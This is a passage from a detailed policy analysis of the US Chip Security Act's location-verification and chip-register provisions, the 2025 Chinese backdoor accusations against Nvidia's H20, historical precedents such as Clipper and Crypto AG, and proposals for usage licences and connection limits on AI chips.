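The June amendment lists three acceptable mechanisms: a periodic audit or stock count at the buyer's site, a periodic statement by a trusted company that it can account for all its chips, and a ping-based location check. The Secretary can accept any other method that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a forbidden country. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) calls pings the toughest of the options.

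That is less strict than the 2025 bill, which would have required location verification for every exported chip. But companies might not get to choose the mildest option, because the Secretary could require different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies, according to the risk of diversion. Only American companies, their subsidiaries and others whom the Secretary considers reliable could use a signed statement, and American companies would also have to show that they keep secure control of the chips through repair and disposal. An American cloud company might therefore sign a form for its data centre in Ireland, while a Malaysian competitor had to answer pings every day.

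A proportionate system should focus on the riskiest buyers. That focus also means that how closely a company is watched would depend partly on its nationality and on what American officials think of it.

A physical inspection can be more intrusive than a ping. An inspector who walks through a data centre may see how many other machines it holds, who works there and perhaps whose equipment is in the next cage, none of which a ping shows. But inspections are occasional and the owner knows when one has taken place, whereas an operator can send pings at any hour for as long as the chip works.

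Owners can also prepare for an audit unless inspectors arrive at random or with very little notice, as nuclear inspectors do. Rehman points out this weakness in the committee's March version, where audits were likewise "periodic".

The Commerce Department would have 210 days to assess the options and report to Congress before imposing anything. It must recommend mechanisms that detect smuggling effectively, are feasible and cost-effective, and protect American technological leadership. Privacy is not one of these criteria, although the department must consult privacy experts during the assessment. A European court would ask whether a less intrusive method could achieve the same goal, but the June amendment does not require the Secretary to do so.

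### When silence becomes reportable

Under the 2025 bill, companies with export authorisations would have had to tell BIS promptly if they obtained "credible information" that something was wrong. Like a bank's duty to report a suspicious transaction, this duty would have begun with evidence about a particular customer.

Under the June amendment, the final rule may instead require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country. A failed internet connection could therefore trigger a report, although companies would first have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Suppose a data centre in Jakarta disconnects its machines from the internet for a month to train a model on confidential medical records. Even with no evidence of smuggling, its supplier might have to file a report unless an inspector or a trusted company could vouch for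 the chips.

This change has a practical reason. A smuggler who unplugs a chip produces no credible information, so a duty triggered only by evidence would miss the easiest method of evasion. The amendment is also narrower because it covers diversion to a "destination of concern" and no longer every change of location or user. Those destinations are the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and any others the Secretary adds.

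### A register of chips and their users

Both versions grant the broadest power in only a few lines. The Secretary may "verify, in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate," who owns an exported chip and where it is, and may keep a record of covered chips that includes "the location and current end-user of each such product". Neither version limits the record to chips that BIS suspects were smuggled.

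The sponsors changed who has to supply the information. The 2025 bill covered anyone with an export licence or other authorisation. The June amendment covers any person involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer, so BIS could ask the company that guards the building as well as the one that sold the chips. The Congressional Budget Office treated a similar duty in the committee's March version as a new federal mandate on businesses that need no licence. It expected the cost of complying to be low because those businesses would have the information readily available.

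For a licensed sale, BIS normally knows the buyer and the intended destination from the application. The register would add what happened afterwards, and it would also cover sales to friendly countries that had not needed a licence. Over time, officials could learn how much computing power each company, university or ministry outside the United States had bought from American suppliers. That information would be valuable to trade negotiators and intelligence agencies even if nobody had smuggled any chips.

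People who rent chips over the internet would probably not appear in the register at first. Export rules generally use "end-user" to mean whoever abroad receives and ultimately uses the goods, and for a rented chip that would usually be the cloud company. But the June amendment also tells the Secretary to look for mechanisms that show whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, and a customer can access a chip without anyone moving it. Chris McGuire, a former White House official whom Shepardson and Freifeld cite, says the December bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. If applicants had to name the customers who wanted access, an official with both the licence records and the register could connect many of those customers to particular data centres. The combined records would reveal much more than a register of buildings and their owners.

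The June amendment would give companies some protection against public exposure by applying a confidentiality clause from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which generally keeps licensing information out of freedom-of-information requests. The same clause directs agencies to share information relevant to export enforcement with one another. The amendment also applies a section that exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court.

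The amendment sets no limit on how long BIS may keep the data. BIS would not need a warrant to search the register, and it would not have to tell a company that an official had looked up its records. It also would not have to publish the number of searches, whereas American courts publish a count of wiretaps, which are far more intrusive, every year.

### What the Secretary could add later

Both versions provide for a second round of mechanisms, and the first version, the 2025 bill, set few limits on them. It required the Secretary to study "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and ways to "modify the functionality" of chips that someone had acquired illegally. The possible purposes included any national security or foreign policy objective that the Secretary considered appropriate. If the Secretary found a mechanism suitable, the department had to require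 it within two years.

The June amendment drops both examples and the catch-all purpose. Its "enhanced" mechanisms must serve listed aims, such as detecting diversion and monitoring the middlemen who smuggle chips. The Secretary may, but need not, impose them. However, the Secretary must also study "any other method" that could prevent unauthorised use, access or exploitation. A check on what a chip is computing might well qualify, since officials can hardly detect unauthorised use without knowing something about the use.

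CALEA, the 1994 wiretap law, left similar room for expansion, and regulators later used it to extend the law to broadband. The Commerce Department could one day require reports on workloads without violating the Chip Security Act as written, so critics who waited for a violation before objecting would be too late.

The Chip Security Act's timetable would give notice of any enhanced mechanisms before they were required. If the president signed the bill at the end of 2026, the first assessment of these mechanisms would be due by the end of 2028, and the Commerce Department would have until the end of 2030 to require any that the assessment recommended. Three more annual assessments would follow the first. The requirements would apply when a company exports or transfers a chip, so they would not automatically cover chips already running abroad.

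Almost all of the privacy language applies to this second round. In the 2025 version, it was a single sentence requiring the Secretary to "prioritize confidentiality" in implementing the later mechanisms. The June amendment refers to "mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risk". Neither version applies the duty to the first mechanisms or to the register. The word "confidentiality" is also undefined in both, so it could mean protecting Nvidia's trade secrets as easily as its customers' privacy.

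For the first round, the June amendment calls for the department to explain how its rules can work in countries with data-privacy laws, and to be flexible where those laws require it. A data centre in Germany could therefore get some protection from German law, while one in a country without such a law would have to rely on the Secretary for protection.

### Phones, laptops and American data centres

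The bill's scope is its strongest protection for ordinary people. The June amendment covers chips designed or marketed for data centres and excludes ordinary central processors, network switches and products meant for use outside data centres. The Secretary must keep revising the definition so that it covers only data-centre hardware. This duty is unusual, because laws more often let officials widen a definition. Extending the checks to phones or home computers would need a new law.

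The first location checks would not need new circuits either, because the June amendment provides that it does not direct the Secretary to mandate checks that require physical changes to hardware. They would use software or firmware and any secret keys the chips already have.

The amendment's requirements concern chips that companies export or transfer abroad, and it provides that nothing in it directs the Secretary to apply them to chips in the United States. The wording leaves a small gap, because the power to keep a record refers to covered chips in general, while the powers to verify a chip's location and to demand information concern exported ones. A court would probably read these provisions together, but Congress could easily keep domestic chips out of the record by adding the word "exported".

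### Does the bill forbid kill switches?

Under the June amendment to the Chip Security Act, the Secretary need not require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which makes a chip work only in a permitted area. The amendment provides that nothing in the section may be construed "to direct the Secretary to" require such a mechanism. This is weaker than the ban some supporters say the act contains, which would prohibit the Secretary from requiring them.

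Supporters can fairly reply that the section leaves most decisions about mechanisms to the Secretary, so a court might read this sentence as limiting that discretion, since it would otherwise have little effect. A kill switch also doesn't show where a chip is, which is the purpose of the first round. But BIS can already attach conditions to export licences, and the amendment preserves its other enforcement powers. Replacing "direct" with "permit" would settle most of the question under this law.

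Critics had grounds for concern about a kill switch. The 2025 bill instructed the department to study methods of changing how a smuggled chip functions, and "kill switch" is a fair description of such a method. By June 2026 the sponsors had moved away from the idea but had not ruled it out.

### Would the data stay with companies?

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gave an assurance that companies would keep the data to themselves unless they had credible evidence of wrongdoing. That is close to the reporting duty in the 2025 bill, but it does not fit the June amendment, under which a failure to confirm a chip's status could be enough to trigger a report. The assurance also leaves out the register in both versions, through which the Secretary could ask for the location and user of every covered chip abroad without suspecting wrongdoing.

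The claim may still prove true in practice. The powers are optional, and BIS might leave the data with Nvidia or a contractor and ask about individual chips only when it had a reason. The Congressional Budget Office expected the ten extra employees to write rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, and did not list running a worldwide tracking network among their tasks.

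A small staff is a weak safeguard, though, because one official can search a database that companies fill in. The next Secretary could also build the full register without going back to Congress. If supporters want the data to stay with companies, the law could require officials to show a reason before they ask for a particular chip's records, as police do for phone records.

### What industry objected to, and what it got

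The June amendment includes the feasibility review that the Semiconductor Industry Association had requested. The longer deadline, the alternatives to pings and the protection against redesigning chips also respond to what companies had said. By the summer of 2026, the text therefore included much of what the industry wanted. In July, however, Senator Jim Banks's office republished a report that the technology industry still strongly opposed all three chip bills.

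The bill also partly addresses Mark Dalton's objection that location checks would give attackers a new target. Both versions require the department to analyse whether the later mechanisms could introduce new vulnerabilities. The June amendment adds that the bill does not direct the Secretary to require a mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. That wording leaves room for a mechanism that undermines it slightly, and someone would have to decide what counts as meaningful. Supporters can reply that audits need no new code.

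Industry also fears that tracked chips will lose sales to foreign ones. The June amendment lets the Secretary waive the requirements only after finding that they place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security, and that they leave a problem that other export powers cannot solve. The Secretary must also give Congress 30 days' notice with a quantitative analysis. No comparable waiver exists for a mechanism that proves more intrusive than Congress expected.

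Supporters respond to the commercial objection by saying they hope reliable checks will lead to looser controls. The 2025 bill mentioned the prospect of "streamlined and larger shipments" for America's partners. The June amendment only requires the Secretary to include any recommendations for more flexibility, so it doesn't guarantee honest buyers anything in return for accepting tracking. The Congressional Budget Office expected BIS to deny more licences under the committee's March version, but expected very few additional people to face penalties.

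Rehman makes the opposite objection, that the bill is too slow. Rehman, who acknowledges having no legal training, calculates that some of its deadlines fall after the date by which AI may have become dangerous. That is a reason for the Commerce Department to move faster than the law requires, but also to take care, because a department in a hurry is more likely to adopt the first system that works and put off deciding who may search it.

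### Is it another Clipper chip?

Critics of chip tracking often compare it with the Clipper chip. The Chip Security Act goes further in one respect, because it would make the checks mandatory from the start, while buying a Clipper phone was voluntary. A foreign company that dislikes the checks could avoid them only by buying from suppliers outside the reach of American export law, and few of them sell the most advanced chips.

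A skilled user could evade Clipper, and a smuggler can unplug a chip tracked under the Chip Security Act, but people with no reason to hide would remain visible in both systems. The executive branch would also control the information in both cases. The government agencies that held Clipper's keys could not refuse a request with the right paperwork, and BIS could look at its own register without asking another agency.

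The comparison fails because Clipper would have given officials the contents of private conversations, while a location check would give them a machine's identity and approximate position, and the register would add a company's name. Nobody needs a spare copy of a chip's secret key, because the chip uses the key only to sign its replies. A thief who broke into the register would learn where the world's AI computing is, which would be a serious loss, but could not use that information to read a customer's files. The government also kept Clipper's cipher secret for five years, whereas the Commerce Department would have to publish its proposed rules and take comments on them.

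Clipper's legal safeguards seem stronger. Police needed a judge's approval to get Clipper's keys, while the June amendment doesn't involve a judge at any point. The lack of judicial approval is easier to accept for the address of a warehouse full of processors than for a telephone call, but it would be much harder to accept if the register came to include the people who rent the processors. The comparison with Clipper is therefore weak for the amendment's location checks, but becomes stronger with each kind of information that officials might add.

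Civil-liberties organisations led the campaign against Clipper but appear to have said little in public about the Chip Security Act. Most objections have come from chip companies and their trade groups, free-market analysts and Chinese commentators, several of whom have financial or national interests at stake. Those interests do not make the objections wrong, but they mean that few of the people reading the bill closely are doing so to protect the people whose information would be recorded.

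The silence makes sense because the bill covers machines that individuals rarely own, and it applies abroad, where American constitutional law gives most of the affected companies little protection. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents.

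## Chinese accusations against Nvidia and the trust of foreign buyers

Foreign companies that cannot rely on the Fourth Amendment can still refuse to buy American chips, and their governments can press them to refuse. China's government did so in 2025, after its internet regulator raised the possibility of backdoors in Nvidia's H20 chip.

Nvidia designed the H20 chip in late 2023 to be weak enough to sell legally in China under US export rules. 德正 (2025), writing for Deutsche Welle's Chinese service, put the chip's performance at 15 to 30% of the flagship H100's, but it brought in 80% of Nvidia's revenue in China. The US government stopped the sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July.

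### The summons over the H20

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington lifted the ban, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 and submit documents, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator gave two reasons for the summons: American lawmakers had called for exported chips to include tracking, and unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

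The first ground was true. In May, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) had described bipartisan support for location checks, and in July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring them. But a proposal for future chips is not evidence about chips already on sale. If the H20 had been reporting its location to Washington, lawmakers would have had less reason to ask for location checks.

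The second ground did not identify an expert, a document or a test. It resembles what independent experts had told Reuters, that much of the technology for location checks was already in Nvidia's chips. The presence of that technology does not show that anyone used it to track a customer. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* found no public evidence for the accusation. Even friendly Chinese commentators were careful. In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, discussed what would follow "if" the chips really had backdoor risks.

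A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The greater threat was a formal cybersecurity review. The regulator had opened one into the American memory chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023. Seven weeks later the company failed it, which forced some operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron.

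### Nvidia's reply

An Nvidia spokesperson immediately replied that the company's chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In August the company published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by its chief security officer, David Reber. In CPO Magazine's view, Reber was addressing American lawmakers at least as much as Beijing, since he spent much of the reply on the Clipper chip.

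Most of his arguments are not about surveillance:

| Argument | Concern |
|---|---|
| Backdoors and kill switches would be a gift to hackers | Theft and sabotage by outsiders |
| A single built-in control is a single point of failure | Security and reliability |
| The law wisely makes companies fix vulnerabilities, not create them | Security |
| A car dealer should not keep a remote control for the buyer's parking brake | Control over the owner's property |
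| Built-in controls would fracture trust in US technology | Foreign sales |
| Nvidia's chips contain no spyware | Surveillance |

The last line denies the accusation without giving an argument. Reber did not discuss what a government could learn from chips' locations, how long it might keep the records or who could search them. He also did not mention location verification, although tracking was half of the Chinese accusation. A location check requires neither remote control of a chip nor access to its data, so both of Nvidia's denials could be true of a chip that someone could locate.

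The security arguments against a kill switch are strong. Reber pointed out that Nvidia's processors run in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems, so a criminal who stole the means to disable them could endanger lives. Breaking into a location system would be much less dangerous.

Reber's Clipper example is weaker. He wrote that researchers found flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with the software, but Matt Blaze's method of forging the chip's access field only hindered police who wanted to listen in. Clipper's central store of keys, which Reber also criticised, would have supported his case better.

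### Between optional software and fixed hardware

Some supporters of chip controls compare them to the feature that finds a lost phone. Reber rejected this because "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". A phone's owner knows about the feature, agreed to it and can switch it off, whereas a kill switch built into a chip would be a flaw that the owner could not remove.

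That describes the two extremes well, but it leaves out the middle case of software that the owner knows about and cannot refuse. In November 2026, Nvidia said it would make one such program, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for foreign companies that rent out its chips. Bloomberg described the wider overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

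Nvidia can say that it literally kept its word of August 2025. The tool is software, the company announced it publicly, and 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, cautions that it is not a built-in GPS tracker or a remote shutdown system. Martin adds that the tool is open source, so customers can inspect at least the published code. But Reber had relied on the user's "knowledge and consent", and consent means less when a cloud company must give it to get the chips. Nvidia had not said when the requirement would start or whether it would cover machines installed while the tool was still voluntary.

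Reber's distinction is also a weak argument against the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act, which would accept audits and software checks. The objection to "hardwiring" no longer applies, so opponents of compulsory location software have to explain what is wrong with the compulsion or with the records.

### Chinese purchases after the summons

Chinese authorities discouraged firms from using Nvidia's H20 chip without waiting for proof that it contained backdoors. By 12 August 2025 they had sent notices to a range of firms, advising most strongly against using the chip for government and national-security work, as Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported. Ten days later Jensen Huang said that China had asked about backdoors and that Nvidia had made it very clear there were none.

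In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop ordering a newer chip that Nvidia had made for China. The newspaper said officials had concluded that Chinese chips were now as good as the ones Nvidia could lawfully sell there. In December President Donald Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers had orders to keep the H200 out. Two weeks later it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch.

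*Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell to 9% in the financial year that ended in January 2026, and that by May the company was leaving data-centre processors for China out of its forecast. It also puts Nvidia's share of China's AI server market at 55% in 2025, down from roughly 95% in 2022, and Chinese firms' share at 41% in 2025. The revenue share is a poor measure of Chinese demand, because it would have fallen even with steady sales in China if Nvidia was growing fast elsewhere.

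Fear of backdoors probably explains little of this decline. American export controls began to take effect in 2022, well before Congress took up location checks, and Washington had blocked sales of the H20 to China for three months. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the chip rose after American cabinet members publicly disparaged it. Beijing also had industrial reasons to want its companies to buy Chinese chips. Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security had warned of backdoors in foreign chips and suggested domestic ones for sensitive posts, advice consistent with both security concerns and industrial policy.

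Some of the Chinese buyers with the most to fear from American surveillance kept buying Nvidia chips. Leong (2026), in *NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University*, describes procurement records showing that a university with close ties to military research had acquired H200s. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reports purchases by universities on a US blacklist. These buyers may not have believed the chips had backdoors, or they may have planned to keep the machines offline so that a hidden tracker could not report anything. Either way, suspicion seems to have influenced officials' recommendations more than engineers' demand for the chips.

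### Crypto AG's cipher machines

China's accusation had no evidence behind it, but American intelligence agencies had used exported equipment to spy before. Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, sold cipher machines to governments to protect their diplomatic and military messages. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF, drawing on an internal CIA history, revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the firm in 1970 through a Liechtenstein foundation that hid their names. More than 120 countries bought Crypto's machines between the 1950s and the 2000s, among them Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American dictatorships.

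A cipher machine of this kind uses a secret setting to generate a long stream of random-looking characters, which it combines with the message. The receiver's machine, with the same setting, produces the same stream and removes it. An eavesdropper who cannot predict the stream learns nothing. The NSA helped design machines whose streams had hidden regularities, so its analysts could sometimes decode a message in seconds that might otherwise have taken them months. The machines did not send anything to Washington, so the agencies still had to intercept the messages. Crypto made secure versions for friendly governments and weak ones for the rest. In the 1980s, its machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

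Most of Crypto AG's employees did not know that the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned the company. Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and questioned him for nine months, but he knew nothing about the arrangement. A sincere denial from a supplier's staff, including Nvidia's, is therefore weak evidence. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The Soviet Union and China never bought the company's encryption machines because they suspected it had links with the West.

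Crypto AG shows that a government can corrupt a supplier for decades without its customers finding out. It is a less direct argument against the Chip Security Act, whose requirements would be public and would not give officials the contents of anyone's messages. Foreign buyers might still suspect an unpublished feature alongside the published one, but they have equal reason to suspect the American chips already in use, whether or not Congress passes the bill. A compulsory check could, however, make a hidden function harder to notice. A network administrator who sees an AI chip exchanging messages with a distant server today would want to know why, but after a mandate such traffic would be routine.

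### Routers opened in transit

The NSA could sometimes tamper with hardware without the manufacturer's help. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 NSA newsletter, copied by the former contractor Edward Snowden, that described how the agency intercepted routers and servers being shipped to foreign targets. Employees took the equipment to a secret location, installed implants that would later contact the NSA, repackaged it and sent it on. A photograph showed them opening a box from Cisco, the largest American maker of network equipment.

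Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, protested to President Barack Obama, and the company later offered to ship equipment for some sensitive customers to addresses unconnected to them. Although Cisco could vouch for a router when it left the factory, it could not guarantee what happened to it on the way to the buyer.

There is a little evidence of commercial harm. Cisco's orders in China fell by 18% in the quarter that ended in October 2013, a few months after the first Snowden disclosures, and one of its executives said the disclosures were making some customers hesitate. But the newsletter was not yet public, and Chinese competitors were growing stronger at the same time, so the figure is at most a rough estimate of the orders lost to suspicion.

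### Trackers hidden in AI server shipments

In August 2025, two weeks after the H20 summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, in a story carried by The Citizen as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. Two people with direct knowledge said officials tracked only selected shipments they considered at high risk of diversion. The trackers were usually in the packaging. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves.

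US agents have put trackers in shipments for decades. In 1985, customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and fitted it with a tracker. One source told Reuters that agents sometimes get a judge's warrant and sometimes only administrative approval, and that a warrant makes the results easier to use in a criminal trial. Agents may tell the manufacturer, but they don't have to. Dell said it was not aware of any such programme.

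These trackers differ from a location check in every chip in ways that matter for surveillance:

| | Hidden tracker | Location check in every exported AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Buyers of selected shipments | Every buyer |
| Who approves it? | A judge or an enforcement official, case by case | Congress and the Commerce Department, once for all chips |
| What limits its use? | Agents have to reach each shipment | Almost nothing, once the system is running |
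| Does the buyer know? | No, unless someone finds it | Yes, because the rule is public |
| How long does it last? | Until someone removes it or the battery dies | As long as the chip stays in service and connected |

Agents must reach each shipment to place a tracker, which restrains the authorities in the same way as the effort of following a car. The disadvantage is that the tracker is secret, so a buyer whom agents wrongly suspected might never learn of it and so could not complain.

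Smugglers have already started looking for trackers. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they routinely search diverted servers for them, and an affidavit in an American prosecution quotes one alleged smuggler telling another to look carefully for a tracker on servers containing H200 chips. Supporters of the Chip Security Act can cite this as evidence that targeted tracking is not enough. But nobody outside the agencies knows how many shipments the trackers have caught, so outsiders cannot tell how much more a check on every chip would achieve.

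The report also gave Chinese state media new material. CGTN's *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* described the devices as often small components on motherboards, which makes them sound like part of the product, whereas Reuters had described devices added to particular shipments. CGTN also said the Chip Security Act provided for a remote kill switch, but the 2025 bill only called for a study of ways to change how smuggled chips function.

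### Who makes the surveillance argument

Nvidia had billions of dollars of Chinese sales at stake when it warned against built-in controls. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused its CEO, Jensen Huang, of spending years raising profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The trade groups that called tracking burdensome represent companies that would have to pay for it.

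CGTN, the Chinese government's English-language broadcaster, reminded viewers of Clipper and of the NSA's collection of data from American internet companies. But China's own counter-terrorism law of 2015 requires telecommunications and internet companies to give the security services technical interfaces and help with decryption, which is more than any version of the Chip Security Act would require. The Chinese government also presents its complaint differently to different audiences. When its embassy in Washington attacked the chip bills in July 2026, the remarks quoted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) were about damage to supply chains, not surveillance.

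A speaker's motive is a reason to doubt claims that only the speaker can check, such as whether a chip contains a hidden function, but it does not make an argument wrong, and anyone can examine an argument. Readers had to trust Reber when he wrote that his company's chips had no backdoors. But they could compare his reasoning that a central control would attract attackers with that of cryptographers who sold no chips and had criticised key escrow in 1997.

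Nvidia's record on smuggling shows why the difference matters. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that in May 2025 Huang dismissed reports of diversion by saying that one of the company's systems weighed nearly two tonnes and that buyers monitored themselves carefully. By December 2026 he accepted that smuggling was happening. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent it, and added that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Both statements suited Nvidia's interests at the time, first in making sales and later in facing an investigation, and neither is evidence of whether a government would abuse a register of chips.

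Supporters also have interests, since companies that develop verification technology would gain customers from a mandate. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends an independent review by NIST, partly to separate workable methods from start-ups' unproven claims. The United States has also used the argument that China now makes. It shut the Chinese manufacturer Huawei out of its telephone networks because Beijing could compel the company to help with spying, and it did so without publishing proof of a backdoor in Huawei's equipment. American officials who accept that reasoning can hardly dismiss a foreign buyer who applies it to Nvidia.

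### Losing foreign customers or gaining them

CSIS makes the fullest argument about foreign trust, saying that the more buyers associate American chips with enforcement, the easier it becomes for rivals in countries such as France, Germany and Israel to present their own chips as neutral. It compares this with the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because they worry that the United States could control it through its software.

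The comparison with the F-35 is only partly convincing. CSIS itself lists rising costs among the reasons buyers are reconsidering the aircraft, and a country can fly an older aircraft more easily than an AI company can compete with older chips. European firms do not yet sell an equivalent of Nvidia's best processors. The H20 episode is better evidence that suspicion can spread without any access mechanism in the chips, since a bill and some remarks by unnamed experts were enough for a regulator to summon Nvidia. Congress could therefore abandon location checks and still not regain China's trust.

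Supporters reply that checks could increase exports. Commerce Department rules issued in November 2026 require a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because officials consider the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Richard Rudometkin, the supplier of Nvidia systems in Malaysia who was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence, told Martin that such rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". A Malaysian company that could prove where its chips were would give officials a reason to treat it differently from a nearby smuggler. Without tracking, that company may face a long wait for a licence or be unable to get the chips.

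This benefit depends on officials relaxing the rules for buyers who pass, and only some countries would receive it. A Chinese customer would not benefit from a check that a chip is outside China. An H20 sold lawfully in China would be allowed to be there, but American intelligence might still learn from its location which laboratory was using it.

CSIS prefers a voluntary scheme in which buyers who verify their chips get faster, simpler access and others go through the ordinary process. That would preserve some of the choice that Reber defended in 2025. Buyers who feared American surveillance could accept the delay, and the number who did would be the first real measure of how much foreign customers mind being tracked.

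## Proposals to check or limit what AI chips compute

The idea of giving easier access to buyers who accept a built-in check is older than the Chip Security Act. When BIS tightened its rules on AI chips in October 2023, it asked for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models, which a location check cannot do, and suggested it might exempt chips with such features from the controls.

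Two reports in January 2024 turned the idea into concrete proposals. At RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues examined licences that a chip would need to run, and limits on how many chips could be connected. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) set out a broader programme in *Secure, Governable Chips*. It would also let chip owners prove facts about their work without revealing the work itself.

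### Licences that run out

A usage licence is a digital file that permits one chip to do a certain amount of work. It is separate from the export licence that lets a company ship the chip. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from that December, calls the scheme "offline licensing", because the file can reach the chip without an internet connection. It would work roughly as follows:

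1. The chip counts the operations it performs.
2. When the count reaches the amount in its current licence, the chip slows down or stops.
3. The owner asks the licensing body, which could be the manufacturer or a regulator, for a new file.
4. The chip checks the file's cryptographic signature and starts counting again.

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training job might achieve 40% of that. A licence for 10²¹ operations would then last about a month:

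10²¹ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

The licensing body would learn which chips were still in use and, from how soon their licences needed renewing, how heavily they were used, but not what they were computing. A smuggler can avoid a location check by unplugging the chip, but its licence would still run out.

The same feature gives the licensing body far more power than a location check does. An official with a kill switch has to send a command, and someone can challenge that decision, whereas an official who controls usage licences only has to delay a renewal. If a government controlled renewals and disliked a newspaper that ran its own AI servers, the servers could stop within a month, and the newspaper would have to go to court after losing the use of them. CNAS argues that licensing would be "consistent and predictable" for users, but that depends on the rules for renewal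 and on who can change them.

CNAS says licences could also make owners keep updating their chips so that manufacturers can fix security flaws. That would make the other safeguards more reliable. But owners could not refuse an update that made the chip record more than before, because without it the chip would eventually stop working.

Later designs would make licences harder to evade. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie proposed putting thousands of small security circuits throughout a chip. Each would check for a valid licence, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them to get the chip working. The design would make an abusive rule as hard to evade as it would make a legitimate one for smugglers.

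### Limits on connected chips

Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly. The RAND report considers a "fixed set", a group of chips that could communicate at high speed with one another but not with chips outside the group. CNAS describes a version in which the exporter could change the limit after sale as training methods changed.

A rough calculation shows what such a limit could achieve. The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At the same 40% efficiency:

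10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

That would take 10,000 H100s about 290 days and a group of 256 about 31 years. A buyer with only small groups of chips could still serve customers or run scientific simulations.

Connection limits are the least intrusive of these proposals, because the chip enforces the rule without having to report anything. However, they may not remain effective for long. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of chips communicate about 500 times less often than usual. As such methods improve, connection limits restrict less, and regulators have more reason to ask what the chips are doing.

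The limits also do little to prevent harmful uses that need few chips. For example, a police state can run a trained face-recognition model on fewer than 10,000 chips.

### Paying for security with market access

In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress proposed encouraging manufacturers to add these features without requiring them to. Each company in certain higher-risk countries could buy the equivalent of 200 H100s a year without an export licence, or 1,700 if the chips had certified security features. The draft rule would let manufacturers qualify with location checks after 60 days and, after ten months, with features that sharply reduced a chip's usefulness for forbidden work, for example by revoking its usage licence. Manufacturers would also have to report regularly to BIS on whether the chips still complied.

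Burga wanted to amend an exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded. The approach could still work with other export rules. Its main advantage is that officials would not force manufacturers to adopt immature technology. Its weakness for privacy is that a foreign buyer who declined the features would get less than an eighth as many chips.

Burga would not send even certified chips to China, because a determined government might break the protections. CNAS also warns that commercial security features generally aren't designed to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware. A usage licence might therefore constrain a law-abiding company in Malaysia more effectively than it would constrain a Chinese military laboratory.

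### The case for verifying large training runs

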